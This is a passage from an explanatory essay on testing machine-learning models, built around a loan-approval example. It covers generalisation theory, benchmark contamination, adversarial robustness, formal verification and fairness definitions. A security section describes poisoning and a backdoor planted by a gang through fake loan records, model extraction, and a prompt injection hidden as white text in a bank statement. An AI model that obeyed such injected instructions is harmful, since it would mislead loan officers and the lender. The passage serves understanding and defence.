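An algorithm that predicts repayment if income is at least *t*, and may choose any *t*, can shatter one applicant by putting *t* above or below that person's income. It cannot shatter two applicants with different incomes, because no *t* predicts repayment for the poorer one and default for the richer one. The VC dimension is therefore 1. If the algorithm may also reverse the rule and predict repayment below the cut-off, it can shatter two applicants but not three, so the VC dimension is 2. The class needs to shatter only one set of the right size, not every set of that size.

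Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, give the classical result that, with high probability, the error rate on new cases is at most the error rate on *n* training cases plus a penalty proportional to √(VC dimension / *n*). A class with four times the VC dimension therefore needs four times as many training cases to keep the same penalty.

Bartlett and Mendelson define the second measure, Rademacher complexity, by how well a class of functions *F* can match random noise:

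*R*ₙ(*F*) = E[ sup | (2/*n*) Σ σᵢ *f*(*X*ᵢ) | ], where the supremum is over all *f* in *F*

To illustrate this, we ignore whether *n* applicants repaid and label each one +1 or −1 by flipping a coin. We then find the function in *F* whose predictions correlate most strongly with these labels, and average that correlation over many rounds of flips and many samples of applicants. A class that can match every sequence of flips scores 2 on this scale. A single income cut-off can match little more than half of 1,000 flips, so it scores close to 0.

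The survey describes Rademacher complexity as the size of the largest set of training data with fixed features that the algorithm can shatter. That description fits what Bartlett and Mendelson call the *empirical VC dimension*. Rademacher complexity is instead an average correlation. The difference matters for the relevance formula, which includes the data distribution *D*, because Rademacher complexity depends on that distribution and VC dimension does not.

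Neither measure is easy to calculate for a realistic model. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) points out that calculating Rademacher complexity exactly on *n* training records requires fitting the model 2ⁿ times, once for each sequence of coin flips. Bartlett and Mendelson prove that a single random sequence gives a good estimate, but the tester must still find the function that best fits that sequence, which is hard for interesting classes of functions.

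The required capacity *R* is a bigger problem. It depends on the full distribution of future cases, and the lender has only a sample. Zhang and colleagues concede that *R* is hard to determine and that people usually approximate it. It is also unclear what the data would "require", because two applicants with identical records may behave differently, so no function of those records can predict every loan correctly. *R* would have to be the capacity that achieves the lowest possible error rate, which is also unknown.

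### What testers measure instead

In practice, testers compare training accuracy with test accuracy. If the loan model is right for 99% of its training records and 90% of the test applicants, the nine-point gap suggests overfitting. If it is right for 90% of both, it is not noticeably overfitting, but it might be underfitting. To find out, the lender could train a more flexible model and see whether both figures rise.

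A single split can give a misleading gap by chance. In *k*-fold cross-validation, the tester divides the data into *k* equal parts, trains on all but one, tests on the remaining part, and repeats this until every part has served once as the test set. Zhang and colleagues mention two weaknesses: it is unclear how much overfitting is acceptable, and cross-validation may miss overfitting when the test data do not represent future data.

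Perturbed Model Validation adds noise to the training data, retrains the model and measures how quickly training accuracy falls. A well-matched model loses accuracy because it cannot fit the noise. An overfitted model loses little because it fits the noise too, and an underfitted model loses little because its accuracy was already low. In tests on four real and nine synthetic datasets, this method gave a clearer signal than 10-fold cross-validation. It is also closer to the idea of Rademacher complexity than the training–test gap is, because it directly checks how readily a model fits noise.

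### Networks that can memorise anything

The relevance formula assumes that excess capacity is bad. The best-known challenge to that assumption is *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), by Zhang (a different Zhang), Bengio and colleagues. They trained image-recognition networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same networks again.

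A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.6 million adjustable parameters, reached 100% training accuracy on both true and random labels. It scored between 86% and 89% on the test images after training on true labels, depending on the training settings, but only 9.8% after training on random ones, about what guessing would give. Networks also fitted images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels spread over 1,000 categories.

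A network that can fit random labels has close to the maximum Rademacher complexity. The penalty in Bartlett and Mendelson's bound is then so large that its upper limit on the error rate is 100% or more, which is uninformative. The VC bound becomes similarly useless. Yet the network generalises well when trained on the true labels. If recognising real pictures needs less than the maximum capacity, *f* is large and the network counts as a poor match for a task it does well.

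Techniques that discourage complex solutions do not explain the result. Inception scored 89.1% on the test with two common ones, randomly cropping the images and penalising large weights, and still scored 85.8% without them. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, the experiments show that explanations based on the network's architecture alone are usually too weak, not that deep networks cannot generalise.

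Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that none of this is special to neural networks. Wilson takes a polynomial with terms up to the 150th power and adds a penalty that grows with the power. The polynomial can fit pure noise perfectly, but it tends toward a simple curve when the data follow one. On this view, it matters which function the algorithm tends to produce, not how many it could have produced.

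Older theory can express this idea. One bound that Wilson discusses depends on the number of bits, *C*, needed to store the trained model after compression. For a model trained on *n* cases, the error rate on new cases exceeds the training error rate by at most

√((*C* ln 2 + 2 ln *C* + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose the lender trained its model on 10,000 loans and wants 95% confidence. If the model compresses to 100 bits, the penalty is 6.4 percentage points. If it needs 10,000 bits, the penalty is 59 points and the guarantee is worthless. The size of the class from which the algorithm chose does not appear in the formula. Wilson cites a bound of this kind that limits the error of a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10 to 16.6%, with at least 95% probability. Wilson therefore offers a way to repair the idea of relevance, but it means replacing the capacity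 of the algorithm with the complexity of the trained model.

Double descent is a second difficulty for the formula. As a network grows, its test error often falls, rises to a peak and then falls again. The peak comes near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the network can just fit all its training data. The classical account of overfitting explains the rise but not the second fall. If the required capacity lies well below the threshold, *f* keeps growing as the network grows, even though a network far beyond the threshold may make fewer test errors than one at the threshold.

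The size of the peak depends on the data. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) reports that more wrong labels in the training set produce a higher peak. In *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024), networks trained on MNIST's handwritten digits showed no peak without added label noise and a distinct one when 10% or 20% of the labels were noisy. However, *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) reports double descent without added label noise on CIFAR-100, a harder image dataset.

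Wilson's explanation is that beyond the threshold, many parameter settings fit the training data perfectly, so the fit no longer determines which one training finds. Simpler solutions make up a larger share of these settings in larger networks, so training is more likely to find one. Wilson also finds the effect in linear models and traces its discovery to 1989. A tester may therefore be able to fix an overfitted model by making it much larger, as well as by making it smaller.

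### Equal scores, different models

When many settings of a model fit the same data, training can produce several models that score equally well on the test but behave differently in use. This is called underspecification, and it means that a good test score does not determine which of these models the lender gets.

Suppose the lender trains its network twice, changing only the random starting weights, and each version is right for 900 of the 1,000 test applicants. The two versions may make the same 100 errors, or they may make entirely different ones and disagree about 200 people. One version might rely mainly on income and the other on postcode, if the two predict repayment equally well in the test data. If a large employer in one town then closes, the first version will respond to the lost incomes, while the second will keep assessing applicants from that town as it did before.

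Neither functional property distinguishes the two versions. They have the same empirical correctness, and they have the same relevance because the same algorithm produced both from the same data, and *f* describes only the algorithm and the data. Their compressed sizes might differ, but the shorter model need not be the one that relies on income. The lender can detect the problem by training several versions and checking for which applicants their predictions disagree. It must still decide which version is right about those applicants, and the original test set may contain too few of them to tell.

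### Why keep relevance at all?

These objections are more serious for the formula than for the category. Measuring correctness shows that a model makes too many errors, and measuring relevance helps explain why. If the loan model scores 80% on the test data and 99% on the training data, the developer might collect more records or constrain the model. If it scores 80% on both, those steps are unlikely to help, and better features or a more flexible algorithm would be more promising. The developer therefore needs the tester to report both scores.

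The lender can also use relevance as an early warning. A large training–test gap indicates that the model has memorised details of particular borrowers, even if its test score meets the requirement. These details may stop being useful when the population changes, and they can contribute to failures of other properties, such as privacy.

This defence supports relevance as a diagnosis, but not really as a requirement. A large gap does not harm applicants if the model predicts new cases well enough. The Inception network trained on the true labels had gaps of about 11 to 14 points and still classified 86% to 89% of the test images correctly. It would make sense for testers to keep measuring relevance but set acceptance limits on correctness.

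### When the test is in the training data

The training–test gap is informative only if the model was not trained on the test data. This is hard to guarantee for large language models, which learn from huge collections of text. Developers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many benchmarks are public, so their questions and answers can end up in the training text. When that happens, the benchmark is contaminated, and a model can score well by recalling answers instead of working them out.

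Suppose a model can answer 70% of new questions of a certain kind. If it has memorised the answers to a fifth of a benchmark and gets 70% of the rest right, it will score 76%. The usual check for overfitting, which looks for a large gap between training and test scores, will not reveal this, because contamination raises the test score and so narrows the gap. A more complete leak would close the gap entirely, and the model would look perfectly matched to its task.

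The effect can arise without any leaked text. Suppose the lender builds 20 versions of its model, all with a true correctness of 90%, and keeps the one that scores highest on the same 1,000 test applicants. If the versions made independent errors, the winner would score about 91.8% on average, by luck. Real versions tend to share many errors, so the inflation would usually be smaller, but it grows as developers try more versions. Zhang and colleagues describe simulations by Gossmann and others in which repeatedly reusing test data in medicine led to overfitting in every setting they tried.

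The most direct way to detect contamination is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty and compare the model's scores on the old and new sets. The difference between the scores serves the same purpose for a language model as the training–test gap does for the loan model. Matching the questions is difficult, however, and a model may also score lower on the new set simply because it is harder.

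Another approach reuses the existing test set. Zhang and colleagues report that Werpachowski and others altered test images to create adversarial examples, which are inputs changed to mislead a model. They then reweighted the errors on the altered images to estimate the error rate on the original distribution. If this estimate differs enough from the ordinary test error, the model probably fits the test set too closely. They tried the method on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, where a slight change to a picture rarely changes what it shows. The method is harder to apply to language, because changing one word in an exam question can change the correct answer.

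Contamination is a fault in the test data, and it means nobody knows how much of its score a model would keep on new questions. It does not prove that the model is bad, because a model trained on every benchmark question might have answered most of them correctly anyway.

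## Robustness and security: with and without an adversary

Robustness concerns how much of a model's test score remains when conditions differ from those of the test. Security concerns people who change those conditions on purpose or misuse the system in some other way. Many failures fit both descriptions, and the formal definitions do not set a clear boundary between the two properties.

### Correctness before and after

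The IEEE glossary defines robustness as the degree to which a system functions correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions. Zhang and colleagues turn this into a subtraction:

*r* = *E*(*S*) − *E*(δ(*S*))

*E*(*S*) is the correctness of the system *S*, and δ(*S*) is the same system after a perturbation to its data, learning program or framework.

Suppose the lender rounds the incomes of its 1,000 test applicants to the nearest hundred dollars and runs the model again. The model is now right for 840 of them instead of 900, so *r* = 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06. A larger *r* means a less robust model, just as a larger value in the relevance formula means less relevance.

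The 0.06 applies only to rounding. If many applicants left out their existing debts, *r* might be 0.20 for the same model. *r* also doesn't show how many predictions changed. Rounding may have only made 60 correct predictions wrong, or it may have made 160 wrong and corrected all 100 of the model's earlier errors. In the second case, 260 applicants in 1,000 get a different answer because of a rounded income, yet *r* is still 0.06. The estimate is also less certain, with a 95% interval from 0.029 to 0.091, compared with about 0.045 to 0.075 when 60 predictions change. It would help if testers reported the number of changed predictions next to *r*.

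### Local and global adversarial robustness

Rounding follows the same rule for every applicant, whatever the model does. An adversary would instead look for the change that misleads the model. Zhang and colleagues give two definitions of robustness against such changes. A model *h* is locally robust at an input *x* if every input within a distance δ gets the same prediction:

for every *x*′: ‖*x* − *x*′‖ₚ ≤ δ → *h*(*x*) = *h*(*x*′)

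The subscript *p* indicates which norm measures the distance, and testers mostly use three. Suppose an applicant overstates their income by $3,000 and understates their debt by $4,000. The L0 norm counts the changed entries, so the distance is 2. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, √(3,000² + 4,000²), or $5,000. The L∞ norm is the largest single change, $4,000.

Rounding to the nearest hundred changes an income by at most $50. The loan model is therefore not locally robust at δ = $50 for any applicant whose prediction changed. Rounding doesn't show that the model is robust for the other applicants, because a different change within $50 might still flip their predictions. If an adversary chose the changes, the model could be right for far fewer than 840 applicants.

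Global robustness makes a similar demand of every pair of inputs:

for every *x* and *x*′: ‖*x* − *x*′‖ₚ ≤ δ → *h*(*x*) − *h*(*x*′) ≤ ε

Here *h* has to be a numerical score, such as the estimated probability of repayment, because labels can't be subtracted from one another. Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, warn that global robustness seems much harder to check than local robustness. Global robustness also has no agreed definition. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) presents this definition alongside several others and concludes that the field still needs a precise one.

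The allowance ε is essential because, as Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) prove in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, no useful model with real-valued inputs can be globally robust if nearby inputs must always get the same label. If you gradually change the details of an accepted applicant into those of a refused one, the prediction must flip somewhere along the way, and two applicants on either side of that point can be as close together as you like. Only a model that gives everyone the same answer avoids this. With the allowance, a useful model can be globally robust, but this may mean little for decisions, since scores of 0.499 and 0.501 differ by only 0.002 yet fall on opposite sides of a cut-off of 0.5.

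Izza and Marques-Silva's proof shows that fragile points exist somewhere, but it doesn't show that a particular applicant is near one. Their further claim, that any classifier testers declare locally robust is not robust, is therefore too strong. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) proposes avoiding the problem by letting the model abstain near the boundary. Global robustness then requires only that no two nearby inputs get different definite answers. The lender could send the abstentions to a loan officer.

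### A model that refuses everyone

Neither formula uses the true label. A model that refuses every applicant never changes its prediction, so it is locally robust at every point, for any δ and any norm. If 800 of the 1,000 test applicants repaid, this model is right for only 200. The subtraction gives 0.20 − 0.20 = 0, a better value than the loan model's 0.06, so it does not reveal the problem either. A robustness figure is therefore meaningful only next to a correctness figure.

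Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, trace the problem to what the tester compares the new prediction with. They distinguish three definitions of a successful adversarial example, where *c* is the true label:

- *Prediction change*: *h*(*x*′) ≠ *h*(*x*). The new prediction differs from the old one.
- *Corrupted instance*: *h*(*x*′) ≠ *c*(*x*). The new prediction differs from the true label of the original input.
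- *Error region*: *h*(*x*′) ≠ *c*(*x*′). The new prediction differs from the true label of the changed input.

The local formula uses prediction change. Under either of the other definitions, the model that refuses everyone fails for all 800 applicants who repaid.

The choice of definition also matters when a perturbation changes the correct label. For example, a loan applicant who actually takes on another $20,000 of debt may default instead of repaying. A model that correctly changes its prediction counts as fooled under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, but not under the error-region definition. Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition because it counts a model as fooled only when the model is wrong, so a perfect model never counts as fooled.

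Testers can rarely apply it in practice because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out, labels for perturbed inputs are usually unavailable. This is the oracle problem again, and it probably explains much of the appeal of prediction change, which needs no true label.

Some fragility may be unavoidable. Diochnos and colleagues studied inputs made of *n* yes-or-no values, with every combination equally likely. They showed that for any classifier with a 1% error rate, an adversary allowed to change about 1.17√*n* values in each input (about 117 out of 10,000) can raise the error rate to 50%. They caution that real images and sounds do not follow this distribution, so the result does not directly apply to them.

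### Random changes and deliberate search

*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) separates adversarial robustness from natural robustness, which concerns changes that arise on their own where a system is used. To test natural robustness, testers add noise, blur or missing entries to the test data and measure correctness again. Some benchmarks use real differences between populations instead. WILDS, for example, tests how well models perform under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives later. Engineers can also simulate hardware errors. Zhang and colleagues describe AVFI, a tool that does this for the sensors, processors and memory of a self-driving car.

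These tests estimate average correctness under the changes the tester tried, with the usual sampling error. They provide no guarantee for other changes. A distance limit does not help much here because natural variation often exceeds it, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) observes. Snow may change almost every pixel in a picture of a road sign by a large amount without changing the sign's meaning.

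Gradient-based search looks for the worst change to an input instead of a typical one. The gradient indicates how much the model's error would grow or shrink if each weight or input value changed slightly. Training uses it to adjust the weights and reduce the error, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to increase the error. A common method, projected gradient descent, changes the input in many small steps and moves it back within the permitted distance of the original whenever a step takes it outside.

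An adversarial example proves that the model is not robust at that input, but failing to find one may only mean that the tester needs a better search method. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe how developers and attackers have responded to each other. Developers countered early single-step attacks by training models on adversarial examples, and attackers responded with multi-step attacks. Developers then turned to defensive distillation. Carlini and Wagner, whose work Zhang and colleagues review, defeated it for every image they tried.

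According to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), adversarial examples made for one model often fool others as well. An attacker without access to a model's gradients can therefore sometimes fool it with examples made on a similar model of their own.

### Rules instead of labels

Metamorphic relations can also expose robustness failures. One such relation for the loan model is that rounding an income should not change the prediction. Another is that raising the income, with everything else unchanged, should not turn a prediction of repayment into one of default.

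The same approach works for training. Zhang and colleagues report that Sharma and Wehrheim altered training data, for example by reordering the rows and columns or shuffling the feature names. Twelve of the 14 classifiers they tested were sensitive to these changes. The order in which a lender lists past borrowers should contain no information about who repays, so a model that depends on that order has learned an accidental feature of the data.

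A test run that finds no violations is weak evidence, because the tester has tried only some of the possible inputs and because even the model that refuses everyone satisfies both rules about income.

### Proving that no adversarial example exists

Formal verification covers every input in a region, while testing covers only the inputs tried. Suppose a simple loan model predicts repayment if income minus twice the debt, in thousands of dollars, is more than 10. An applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 18 scores 14. If both figures may be wrong by up to 1, the lowest possible score is 49 − 2 × 19 = 11, so no error of that size can change the prediction. If they may be wrong by up to 2, the lowest score is 48 − 2 × 20 = 8, which changes the prediction, so an income of 48 and a debt of 20 form an adversarial example.

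A neural network has many layers of such sums, with non-linear steps between them. A verifier can carry the range of possible values from layer to layer, but the range often becomes too wide because the calculation assumes that all the values in a layer can reach their extremes at once. If the final range includes both predictions, the result is inconclusive. The verifier can split the problem, for example by dividing the range of incomes in two, and try to prove each part separately. This method is called branch and bound.

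The field's annual competition gives a good picture of what these tools can handle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 tools and 30 benchmarks with 3,618 test cases. Each case consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 25 benchmarks the year before. In 2026, a correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, so guessing would raise a tool's score only if more than 15 in 16 guesses were right.

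The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines range tracking with branch and bound. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had the AI coding tool Claude Code write the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months.

Network size remains a limitation. One benchmark, with 186 cases, uses aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and about 13,000 parameters. The largest network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, appears in only 18 cases and is still far smaller than a large language model. Each robustness case also covers only a limited region, such as the neighbourhood of one picture, so a proof for 100 pictures does not extend to any other picture.

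A proof about a neural network can fail to hold for the running program because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while computers round them. Earlier verification competitions accepted counterexamples that met the specification only approximately, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required inputs to meet the specification exactly. A counterexample whose output missed the specification by up to 0.0001 still earned full points, but it no longer counted against a tool that had proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results extremely close to a boundary can still depend on how a computer runs the network.

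Randomised smoothing gives a weaker guarantee but works with almost any model. The tester adds random noise to an input many times and takes the most common prediction. If *p*₁ is a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that get this prediction, *p*₂ is an upper bound on the share that get the runner-up, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the prediction holds within an L2 distance of

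(σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. Suppose the noise affects only income and has a standard deviation of $1,000. If *p*₁ is 90% and *p*₂ is 10%, no change in income of less than about $1,280 can alter the result. The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the original model's single prediction, and it holds only with high probability because the tester estimates the shares from a sample.

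Cullen and colleagues argue that such certificates guarantee less than users may assume. A certificate gives a distance within which the prediction cannot change, but the prediction may already be wrong. An input that an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate. A guarantee in one norm may cover little in another. For an image with 10,000 values, an L2 distance of 1 allows each value to change by at most 0.01 if all change equally. Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection can still improve security, but worry that the word "guaranteed" will lead users to neglect other measures.

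### Evasion, poisoning, extraction and injection

Zhang and colleagues define security as a system's resilience against harm, danger or loss that people cause by manipulating its components or accessing them illegally. Three established kinds of attack target the input, the training data and the model itself, and a fourth has emerged with language models.

In evasion, an attacker changes an input so that a trained model misjudges it, as a fraudster might by adjusting the figures on a loan application. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports an attack on a system in production use, where changing just a few bytes in a file was enough to evade detection. The researchers note that outsiders may not suspect that such a system contains a machine-learning model. They urge others to attack whole systems and cause a specific harm, instead of attacking a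 model and imagining an application for it.

Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker adds harmful records to the training data. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) treats backdoors as a special case, in which the model learns to give a wrong answer when the input contains a certain trigger but otherwise behaves normally. A gang could plant a backdoor in the lender's model without breaking into anything, by taking out hundreds of small loans, naming the same invented employer on each form, and repaying them all. Once the lender retrains its model on these records, naming that employer may be enough to get a large loan that nobody intends to repay. The model could still be right for 900 of the 1,000 test applicants, because none of them names that employer.

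A defence against evasion may not work against poisoning. As *From Approximation to Emergence* explains, an evasion attack searches around one input to a fixed classifier, while a poisoning attack targets the learning algorithm through its data. Training on adversarial examples can make the classifier more stable near each input but may not reveal a backdoor. Removing unusual training records can stop some poisoning, but it does not guarantee that nearby inputs get the same prediction.

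In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many inputs and trains a copy on its answers. A rival could submit thousands of invented applications and train a close imitation of the loan model. The original remains as correct as before, so *r* is 0, but the lender has lost the advantage it paid for. Duddu and colleagues describe a defence called watermarking, in which the owner trains the model to give unusual answers to a few secret inputs. If a suspected copy gives the same answers, the owner has evidence of theft. The watermark can be a backdoor planted by the owner.

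In prompt injection, an attacker puts an instruction in the material a language model has to process. The model may follow it because the developer's instructions and the material both reach the model as text. Suppose the lender uses a language model to summarise applicants' bank statements for a loan officer. An applicant could add an instruction in white letters to describe the finances as excellent. The consequences can be worse if the model can also send emails or approve payments, because the hidden text can then cause actions as well as wrong answers.

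The formulas for adversarial robustness fit prompt injection poorly because they limit the attacker to small changes, while an injected instruction may be a whole paragraph. There is also no natural norm for the distance between two bank statements. A tester can still compare the summaries of a statement with and without the hidden line, which is a metamorphic test.

### What the survey left out

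Zhang and colleagues mention model stealing but review only the security problems related to robustness. This makes sense for a survey of testing, because a tester can perturb inputs and count the errors but has no similar count for a stolen model. As a result, the security problems they review mostly involve wrong predictions.

The restriction leaves out extraction and ordinary break-ins, such as when an intruder copies the model file or replaces it with another. It also makes security look more like a branch of robustness than their own definition does. An attack that slows a model down belongs partly to efficiency, and one that reveals whose records the model learned from belongs partly to privacy.

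### Where to draw the line

One obvious way to separate robustness from security is by whether an adversary is present. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) reads Article 15 of the AI Act this way, placing unintentional causes under robustness and deliberate ones under cybersecurity. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page fits this reading. It calls for resilience to errors, inconsistencies and faults, and lists poisoning and adversarial examples among the cyber-attacks that providers must prevent. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the group of high-risk systems that includes credit scoring.

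Usage is inconsistent, even within EU law. Nolte and colleagues point out that the EU's Cybersecurity Act does not separate deliberate causes from accidental ones. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), discussing the same Article 15, uses "robustness" for a system's ability to keep working when people deliberately try to bypass its safeguards.

Testers could separate robustness from security in at least two other ways. They could assign average-case failures to robustness and worst-case failures to security. Or they could assign a failure to robustness if it damages the correctness of the model's answers, and to security if it damages something else, such as the model's secrecy or its owner's control over it.

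Three borderline failures show how these lines differ:

- *A new machine.* A hospital replaces its X-ray machine, and a diagnostic model that learned from the old machine's images makes more mistakes.
- *A wrong income.* An applicant who earns $40,100 enters $41,000, and the loan model wrongly predicts repayment. The applicant may have mistyped the figure or lied.
- *A helpful website.* A price-comparison site forwards thousands of genuine applications with the lender's permission. It uses the answers to build a tool that predicts the lender's decisions.

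| Failure | Adversary? | Average or worst case? | What is damaged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New machine | No: robustness | Average: robustness | Correct answers: robustness |
| Wrong income | Depends on the applicant's intent | Depends on how common such errors are | Correct answers: robustness |
| Helpful website | No: robustness | Neither | Secrecy of the model: security |

All three lines put the model's failure on the new machine under robustness, but it could also be a correctness failure. The correctness formula covers future cases, and if those come from the new machine, the model is less correct than its test suggested. The loan model's fall from 90% to 84% when more self-employed people applied could also be classified either way, so a tester could report a correctness of 0.84 or an *r* of 0.06. Calling it a robustness failure would be reasonable if the lender had specified the original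 population and treated the new one as a disturbance.

The wrong income is hard to classify by visible behaviour because the typing error and the lie produce the same input, prediction and loss, so nobody can distinguish them by testing the model. Intent does affect how often the failure will happen. *gRoMA* (2023) argues that a safety-critical system can be robust enough if it is sufficiently unlikely to encounter adversarial inputs. This is sensible for typing errors, but a fraudster will look for the unlikely input and may then sell it to others.

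The website case is a problem for separating robustness from security by whether there is an adversary. That test would make the case a robustness failure, even though no prediction has changed. The case also falls outside Zhang and colleagues' definition of security, because the site neither manipulated anything nor gained illegal access. Yet the lender has lost much the same thing as it would if a rival had extracted the model.

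Dividing failures into average and worst cases is the least effective way to separate robustness from security. Engineers want worst-case guarantees for collision avoidance even when nobody is trying to make aircraft collide. A fraudster who submits a thousand randomly altered forms is an adversary, even though each form is no more dangerous than an honest mistake.

Classifying failures by what they damage fits the property scheme best, since a requirement exists to protect something. The drawback is that evasion becomes a robustness failure, contrary to Nolte and colleagues' reading of the AI Act. Testers would still need to know about adversaries, but the requirement could tell them. The lender might require the model to be right for 800 applicants in 1,000 when people make honest mistakes of up to $1,000 in reporting their incomes, and for 700 when a fraudster chooses the mistakes. Testers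 would use random changes to check the first requirement and gradient-based search or a proof to check the second.

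## Fairness and privacy: claims about groups and individuals

Measures of correctness and robustness average over everyone a system judges. Fairness requirements compare groups or individuals with one another, and privacy requirements limit what a system reveals about the people whose records it learned from. Both have precise mathematical definitions, but the main definitions of fairness usually conflict with one another, and the standard definition of privacy describes the program that trains a model, so testers cannot check it by examining the finished model alone.

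### Four definitions of fairness

Suppose the lender's 1,000 test applicants belong to two groups, A and B, which differ in a protected attribute such as sex or ethnicity. In each group, the model approves 90% of the people who repay and 10% of those who default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Repay, approved | 432 | 180 |
| Repay, refused | 48 | 20 |
| Default, approved | 12 | 20 |
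| Default, refused | 108 | 180 |

The model is right for 90% of each group. Whether it is fair depends on the definition:

- *Demographic parity* requires the same approval rate in both groups. The model approves 74% of A (444 of 600) and 50% of B (200 of 400), so it fails.
- *Equalised odds* requires the same approval rate among those who repay, and the same approval rate among those who default. The rates are 90% and 10% in both groups, so the model passes.
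- *Predictive parity* requires that the same share of approved applicants repay. The share is 97.3% in A (432 of 444) and 90% in B (180 of 200), so the model fails.
- *Individual fairness* requires similar people to get similar decisions. The table contains only group totals, so it cannot settle this.

Members of either group could complain. Applicants in B get fewer approvals, but 31% of the people refused in A would have repaid, compared with 10% in B, so a refusal in A is about three times as likely to be a mistake.

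Demographic parity is the easiest of the group definitions to check because it needs no information about who repaid. It also resembles the four-fifths rule in US employment law, under which a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact (*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, 2026). The approval rate in B is only 68% of the rate in A.

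Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to demographic parity. First, a lender could satisfy it by carefully choosing 300 good borrowers from A and picking 200 people from B at random, which might happen if it had little data about B. Second, a perfect model would violate parity because it would approve exactly those who repay, 80% of A and 50% of B, and so would do even worse on the four-fifths rule than the actual model.

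They propose equalised odds instead, which a perfect model always satisfies. They also define a weaker version, equal opportunity, which requires equal approval rates only among those who repay. Both versions are hard for the lender to check in practice, because they depend on how many refused applicants would have repaid. The lender knows this only for its test applicants, all of whom received loans in the past.

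Deleting the protected attribute from the data does not solve the problem because, as Hardt and colleagues point out, other features can reveal the attribute. For example, a postcode may indicate ethnicity, and a lender that keeps no record of ethnicity cannot measure the effect.

### Why the definitions conflict

The loan model passes equalised odds and fails predictive parity because the groups repay at different rates. Let *p* be the share of a group that repays, TPR the share of repayers the model approves, FPR the share of defaulters it approves, and PPV the share of approvals that are repaid. In a group of *N* people, the model approves TPR × *p* × *N* repayers and FPR × (1 − *p*) × *N* defaulters. Dividing the second number by the first gives (1 − PPV) / PPV, and rearranging gives the equation that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses to prove the conflict:

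FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but a different *p*, their FPRs must also differ, except in extreme cases such as a model that never approves a defaulter.

In the loan example, *p* / (1 − *p*) is 4 in A and 1 in B. Suppose the lender wants 97.3% of approved loans in B to be repaid, as in A, while still approving 90% of repayers. The model could then approve only 5 of B's 200 defaulters (2.5%), compared with 10% in A. The lender could instead lower A's repayment rate on approved loans to B's 90%, but only by approving 48 of A's 120 defaulters (40%). Either way, equalised odds no longer holds.

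Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for models that output a probability. They consider three conditions:

- *Calibration within groups*: of the applicants in each group with a score of 0.7, 70% repay, and likewise for every other score.
- *Balance for the positive class*: those who repay have the same average score in both groups.
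- *Balance for the negative class*: those who default have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal repayment rates or the model predicts perfectly. The loan example shows why. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its repayment rate. Let *u* be the average score of repayers and *v* the average score of defaulters, which balance requires to be the same in both groups:

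0.8*u* + 0.2*v* = 0.8 (group A)

0.5*u* + 0.5*v* = 0.5 (group B)

The only solution is *u* = 1 and *v* = 0, so every repayer must score 1 and every defaulter 0.

A lender might accept small balance gaps, but *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves a lower limit on them. For calibrated scores, a weighted average of the two gaps is at least the difference in base rates (here, repayment rates) multiplied by the average distance between score and outcome. With repayment rates of 80% and 50% and an average distance of 0.2, this weighted average must be at least 0.06. A more accurate model allows smaller gaps. This fits an empirical result summarised in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), that allowing small violations can make several criteria achievable together, especially with better models. The same paper shows that the conflict need not arise for models that predict a quantity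 instead of a yes-or-no outcome.

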